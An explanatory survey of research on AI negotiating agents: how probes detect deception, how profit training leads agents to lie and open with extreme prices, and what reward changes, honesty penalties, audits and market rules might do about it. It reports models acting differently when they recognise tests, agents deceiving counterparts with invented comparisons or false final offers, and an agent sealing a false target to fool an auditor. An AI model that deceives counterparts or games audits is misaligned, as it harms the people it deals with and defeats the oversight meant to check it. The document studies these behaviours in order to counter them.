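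In any simulated negotiation, a model that recognises the test may bargain differently than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts.

### Internal activity

That finding came from probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers often score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5.

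Probes can detect some kinds of deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on reasoning versions of the larger ones. The paper also reports between 20 and nearly 100 separate patterns related to deception, depending on the model, so there is no single signal to watch.

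*Rift* (2026) tested lies that models made up themselves in a bluffing game. Its measure separated every lie from a truthful answer about the same fact, even when the model was told to hide the deception. The samples were small, with 24 lies from one model and 11 from another. The models lied in a game that rewarded bluffing and told the truth in one that rewarded helping a teammate, so the measure may partly reflect the difference between the games.

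A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when set to 1%. False alarms also accumulate over a long negotiation. At the 2% setting, about 18% of honest ten-turn negotiations would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

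The *AgentDecept* probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts written by Google's Gemini. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the transcripts rather than a plan inside Gemini.

None of these probes is designed to detect anchoring. When an agent just names a price of $700, there is no lie to detect, because a price on its own isn't a false statement. Training an anchoring probe would require examples with the same opening price but different reasons for it. Otherwise, the probe might learn only to recognise high numbers.

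### What a deployed system could record

Outside the laboratory, an agent has to keep its principal's limit from the other side. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The agent needs both numbers, but a seller who learned the higher one could demand more.

Even a simple log is risky because the opening price is public. If the log records a $700 opening as 25% above target, anyone who reads it can work out that the target is $560. Rounding helps only a little, since "between 20% and 30% above target" still places the target between about $538 and $583.

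A firm could instead keep the sensitive part secret. Before the first offer, the system would save the target, the limit, the planned concessions, the market prices it consulted, the principal's instructions and the agent's private notes, since those notes often state the limit. It would then publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The record should include a long random number, or an outsider could try likely prices until one produced the right code.

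An independent auditor could open a sample of the records and publish only totals, such as how often opening offers were more than 20% above target across 10,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu note that companies already use approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off alongside procurement agents, so this would add to existing controls.

An agent could still seal a false target, such as $690, to make a $700 opening look honest. The auditor can check for this by comparing the agent's recorded targets with the prices it accepts. If the agent keeps recording $690 but selling at $560 to buyers who offered little resistance, $690 isn't its real target.

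## Whether training can remove the tactics

To stop an agent from opening high as a tactic, a firm could change the agent's reward, its training examples, its instructions, or the rules of the market it trades in. Most experiments on these changes measured honesty or profit, so we often have to infer how the changes affect opening offers.

### Changing the reward

Suppose a buyer can pay up to $60 and a seller will accept no less than $20. A reward based on the buyer's share of the surplus, like the one that led to extreme openings in Liu and colleagues' training, is 0.875 at a price of $25 and 0.5 at a price of $40. If a moderate opening always leads to $40, an extreme opening that leads to $25 when it succeeds has a higher expected reward as long as it succeeds more than 57% of the time.

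Rewarding the buyer with the product of the two sides' surplus shares reverses the incentive. The reward is about 0.11 (0.875 × 0.125) at a price of $25 and 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) at $40, so the buyer does worse at $25 even if the seller never walks away.

The cost to the principal is $15 on this purchase. A trainer could compromise by giving the buyer's share more weight. The last column below uses exponents of 0.7 for the buyer's share and 0.3 for the seller's, which makes $32 the best price.

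| Final price | Buyer's share | Product of shares | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| $32 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| $40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both products are proposals, and the trainer must know each side's limits to use them. Those limits are easy to know in a simulation but not with real sellers.

They also set no limit on how low the buyer can open, because only the final price counts. A buyer could offer $5, which is below the seller's floor, then climb to $40 and still collect the full reward. If the seller opens at $75 and splits the difference, the buyer has to open at $5 to reach $40. The Craigslist buyer that Hua and colleagues trained had the same problem, since its reward also depended only on the final price.

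A trainer could instead penalise extreme openings directly. But the buyer would still profit from a low price and could pursue one by falsely calling a later offer final. This is a prediction, but an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggests that messages and price offers can each contribute to a negotiator's results. One of their profit-trained buyers lost nearly all its price advantage when it couldn't send messages, so a penalty on openings would have missed most of what it did to get low prices. Their profit-trained seller kept its high prices without messages, but in one condition the share of negotiations it closed fell from 63% to 2.5%.

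### Counterparts that leave, remember or punish

An agent learns to be stubborn if its training partner tolerates it. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), an early study of models that bargained over how to divide a set of items, found this when it tested the models with people. Models trained to reach a goal bargained for 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for a model that only imitated human dialogue. The goal-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

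The obvious remedy is to train the model against a partner that walks away as readily as a person would, but that partner would have to walk away often. In the earlier bicycle example, the extreme opening paid off as long as it led to a deal more than 59% of the time, so a buyer that walked away from a third of negotiations would still teach the seller to open at $700. Liu's buyer also met many refusals partway through training, but it raised its openings only slightly and then lowered them again.

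The tactic could be less profitable against a partner that remembers earlier deals. Suppose an extreme opening gains the seller $60 today, but the buyer then pays $20 less in each of the next five deals. The seller loses $40 overall. It can learn this only if the trainer rewards it for the whole series. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents kept no memory between negotiations. The argument for this remedy rests mainly on rather thin evidence about resentment among people.

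Miceli-Barone and colleagues had one model play both buyer and seller and learn from both roles, which might have taught buyers to resist whatever tactics sellers learned. Instead, prices moved in the seller's favour, and so many deals failed that the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. In one condition, the price in completed deals rose by 21% of the surplus, but once failed deals were counted, the seller gained only 15% on average and the buyer lost 22%.

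### Learning from people's preferences

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tried to replace profit with a measure of what people want from a negotiation. In a survey of 180 people, each participant compared 20 pairs of model negotiations and picked the better one from the buyer's point of view. The researchers then fitted a score to the choices of those who passed an attention check:

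MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's surplus share. NP is how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer, as a fraction of the distance from that offer to the seller's cost. AR is how closely the item matches the one the buyer wanted. The score predicted people's choices better than profit did (AUROC 0.80 versus 0.68).

However, nothing in this score discourages extreme openings. It doesn't measure honesty, the buyer's own first offer or the seller's share. In the $60 and $20 example, if the seller opens at $70 and the item is the right one, MERIT is 2.79 for a final price of $25 and 2.14 for $40, so the lower price scores higher, as it does when the measure is profit. The buyer's score also rises when the seller's opening price is inflated. If the seller had opened at $100, a final price of $40 would score 2.27. The survey seems to have captured people's satisfaction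 in bringing down a high price, which is part of why extreme openings work on them.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the negotiations people preferred. When several similar products were on offer, the model's deal rate rose from 65.3% to 93.1%. With a single product, the rate hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.6%. The paper doesn't report the fine-tuned model's opening offers, honesty or profit in dollars.

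The model was fine-tuned on negotiations whose instructions allowed buyers to be "deceptive or cunning", so the training data was not honest dialogue. The researchers warn that such a benchmark could normalise lying. The result does show that a modest amount of fine-tuning can change how often a model reaches a deal.

### Penalties for deception

The best test of an honesty penalty uses a different kind of sales conversation. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a model had to persuade a simulated buyer to come and see a house. The model was given the facts about five features, such as the size of the house, and the buyer treated most of its claims as true.

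One study measured deception by how much further the buyer's beliefs were from the truth after the conversation than before it. This measure, called "belief misalignment", correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.79, better than counting lies did. It can also detect statements that are technically true but mislead the buyer.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways. Task reward measures the seller's success at its own goal.

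| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning on a filtered set of examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding success and penalising deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, penalising deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training with the PPO algorithm cut belief misalignment by 78% compared with the standard version, but the model also lost about a quarter of its task reward. That loss may come from the training methods rather than the penalty for deception. Training with KTO, another algorithm, lowered reward just as much when it rewarded only success, and adding the penalty reduced deception without lowering reward further. Fine-tuning on filtered examples seems to be a better tradeoff, since it halved belief misalignment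 and kept almost all of the reward.

The improvement is probably smaller than the PPO figure suggests, because the training reward and the test used the same measure. The experiment also didn't involve haggling over price. This penalty would not apply to a bare opening offer of $700 unless the trainer also tracked what the buyer thought the item was worth.

Liao and colleagues (2022) trained a bargaining model with a falsehood detector and a reward that discouraged lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite this work and argue that developers will need something similar before deploying negotiators trained for profit. In their own study, the drop in honesty after profit training also appeared with goods in three higher price ranges, so restricting an agent to unfamiliar products wouldn't restore its honesty.

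### Written principles and instructions

Telling a model to be honest is easier than retraining it, but much less dependable. In Abdulhai and colleagues' house task, belief misalignment was lower with an instruction to be truthful for Google's Gemma 2 27B (0.33, compared with 0.48 without it), but higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.75, compared with 0.67).

Training a model on written principles may work better, but it didn't prevent misleading claims in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' simulations. Claude Opus 4.7, which is trained on a constitution of such principles, had the lowest average honesty score of the five off-the-shelf models, 1.11 out of 4. Playing a role may explain part of this, but the result is still a reason to test whether such principles work in negotiations.

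An agent can be told to consider the other side without doing much worse for its principal. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus gained six times as much, so a firm with a considerate agent could more than make up the difference by using a better model.

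### Rules for the market

A platform could restrict what agents do without retraining them. The simplest rule would require an agent that mentions a market price to cite a source the other side can check. This would have exposed the Craigslist buyer that invented its comparisons. It might also weaken anchors, since they affect people with relevant knowledge somewhat less. However, the rule is still only a proposed remedy for extreme openings by models.

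The evidence is better for disclosing both sides' limits. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' simulations, disclosure made opening offers beyond the other side's limit rare. Nearly every negotiation still ended in a deal, and the average split was close to even. The researchers didn't score honesty when limits were disclosed.

Surprisingly, when only the seller was told the other side's limit, buyers took 15 to 18 percentage points more of the surplus than when both limits were hidden. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed seller settled because it had information showing a good deal was available, while the uninformed buyer kept pushing. It would be unwise to rely on such restraint, because their profit-trained seller had the same information and pushed the average price above the buyer's limit.

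A real platform would also have to learn the limits, and a seller with a floor of $400 could report $550. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that when both limits are private, no voluntary system can in general both reward honest reporting and guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. Publishing a range instead of an exact limit is less intrusive, but agents that knew only a range opened near whichever end suited them. A narrower range might leave less room for this, but the researchers in that study did not vary the width.

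Another proposal is to cap offers, which would limit extreme openings directly. Suppose similar bicycles sell for $520 and the platform allows offers within 20% of that, from $416 to $624. A seller that would have asked $700 now asks $624. If the buyer counters at $420 and they split the difference, the price is $522 instead of $560. The platform doesn't have to work out why the seller chose its number. But the cap could become everyone's standard opening, and it would be unfair to the owner of an unusually good bicycle.

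Human approval works only if it comes before the agent makes its opening offer. Someone who approves a sale at $560 can't tell whether the agent opened at $580 or $700. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people set their asking prices in an interview before the agents started, which gave them some control over the opening. Early approval makes clear who chose the opening price, but a principal who wants to lowball can still approve a lowball offer.

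### Anthropic's talks with law firms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a fair outcome. Colliander and a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), summarise the report.

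One source said Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The open questions included how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. A second source said the company had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, so these are reported ideas and not a policy. Neither source mentioned a rule about opening offers.

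Lawyers' rules may be an awkward model for honest agents, because they could permit more bluffing about limits than Claude's constitution does. A signed mandate could bar the agent from opening above $650 or inventing a rival buyer, but the counterpart hasn't signed it and may never see it.

Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggest that agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. A duty to seek the best price could push an agent towards extreme opening offers if those offers get better prices.

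### Loyalty to the principal

Liu and colleagues, who studied sellers with several buyers, argue that training agents to be polite and cooperative makes them concede when they should be looking for someone willing to pay more, and that conceding then fails the person they work for.

The MERIT experiments give that argument some support. In one method, a program set the buyer's offers, starting at half the buyer's budget and rising in equal steps to the full budget. The table compares this method with two in which the model chose its own offers, one with an ordinary prompt and one with the MERIT formula in the prompt. Each cell gives the deal rate and the average profit per attempt, counting failures as zero.

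| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Fixed schedule from 50% | MERIT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6%, $22.50 | 50.4%, $25.10 | 99.1%, $30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100%, $14.40 | 12.2%, $6.30 | 99.8%, $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8%, $6.10 | 67.1%, $40.60 | 99.8%, $19.60 |

With the low schedule, Sonnet's principal would have made more than six times as much as with the ordinary prompt, even though a third of the negotiations failed. DeepSeek's principal would have lost more than half its profit by the same change. The schedule and the seller were the same for both models, so the buyer's messages or its decisions about when to stop must have mattered a lot. GPT-5.1 did best with an approach other than the rigid low opening or its usual behavior.

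These profits don't measure how the other side fares. Bergemann and colleagues found that when no price suited both parties, aggressive strategies led opponents to accept deals beyond their own limits. Those negotiations should have ended without a deal, and an agent that always opens aggressively will sometimes profit from a counterpart that fails to see this.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at one agent at a time. The table below shows the price of the bicycle when both sides settle midway between their opening offers.

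| | Buyer opens at $420 | Buyer opens at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens at $580 | $500 | $440 |
| Seller opens at $700 | $560 | $500 |

Each side gains $60 by making a more extreme opening offer, whatever the other does. If both do it, the price is $500 again, but the risk of no deal is greater. An agent trained to be moderate will cost its principal money if its rivals are not. A rule that binds both sides needn't cost either of them anything, so a cap or a shared norm is more promising than restraint by one company.

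### Banning lies but allowing high openings

One compromise is to let agents name any price but forbid them to lie. This only works if someone can check their claims. A program can compare "I can't go below $2.30" with a recorded floor of $1.32, but it has no such record for "a fair price". A general ban on lies would also require separating lies from misleading truths, and judge models disagree on where that boundary is. The ban should therefore start with claims that can be checked against records, such as those about limits, costs, rival offers and the condition of the goods.

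The agent would also need a consistent answer to "Is that your lowest price?" It would have to refuse to answer every time, because refusing only when it has room to come down would reveal that it has room. A truthful agent does benefit when it makes a "final offer", because counterparts can believe the offer is final once they know that the agent will walk away.

The principal seems to lose little when an off-the-shelf model negotiates honestly. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations over several issues and found that for each standard-deviation increase in how much more one side lied than the other, that side's share of the surplus was only 1.9 percentage points higher. This is a correlation among completed deals, so it doesn't prove that the lies earned the extra share.

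In the MERIT paper's one-product markets, the average deal rate was 78.4% without permission to deceive and 78.6% with it, and the average MERIT score rose by only about 0.07. The paper reports a larger effect, a 10.6-point increase in deal rates when deception was allowed, but most of that increase comes from comparing a simple one-product market with a deceptive market that offered several products. A profit-trained buyer that relies on its messages could lose more without deception.

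A proper test would train four groups of agents for profit: one with no restriction, one with a penalty for checkable lies, one with a cap on opening offers, and one with both. If the penalty reduced lying but opening offers became more extreme, the agents would have replaced one tactic with the other. The cap alone might lead agents to lie more. Each group should negotiate with people as well as models, with failed negotiations counted as zero profit.

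The compromise seems workable between experienced negotiators even before such a test. First-time buyers would need more protection, such as market prices they can check, shown alongside the opening offer. A ban on lies wouldn't stop decoy requests to donors either, so fundraising agents would also need a rule allowing them to ask only for amounts the charity hopes to receive.
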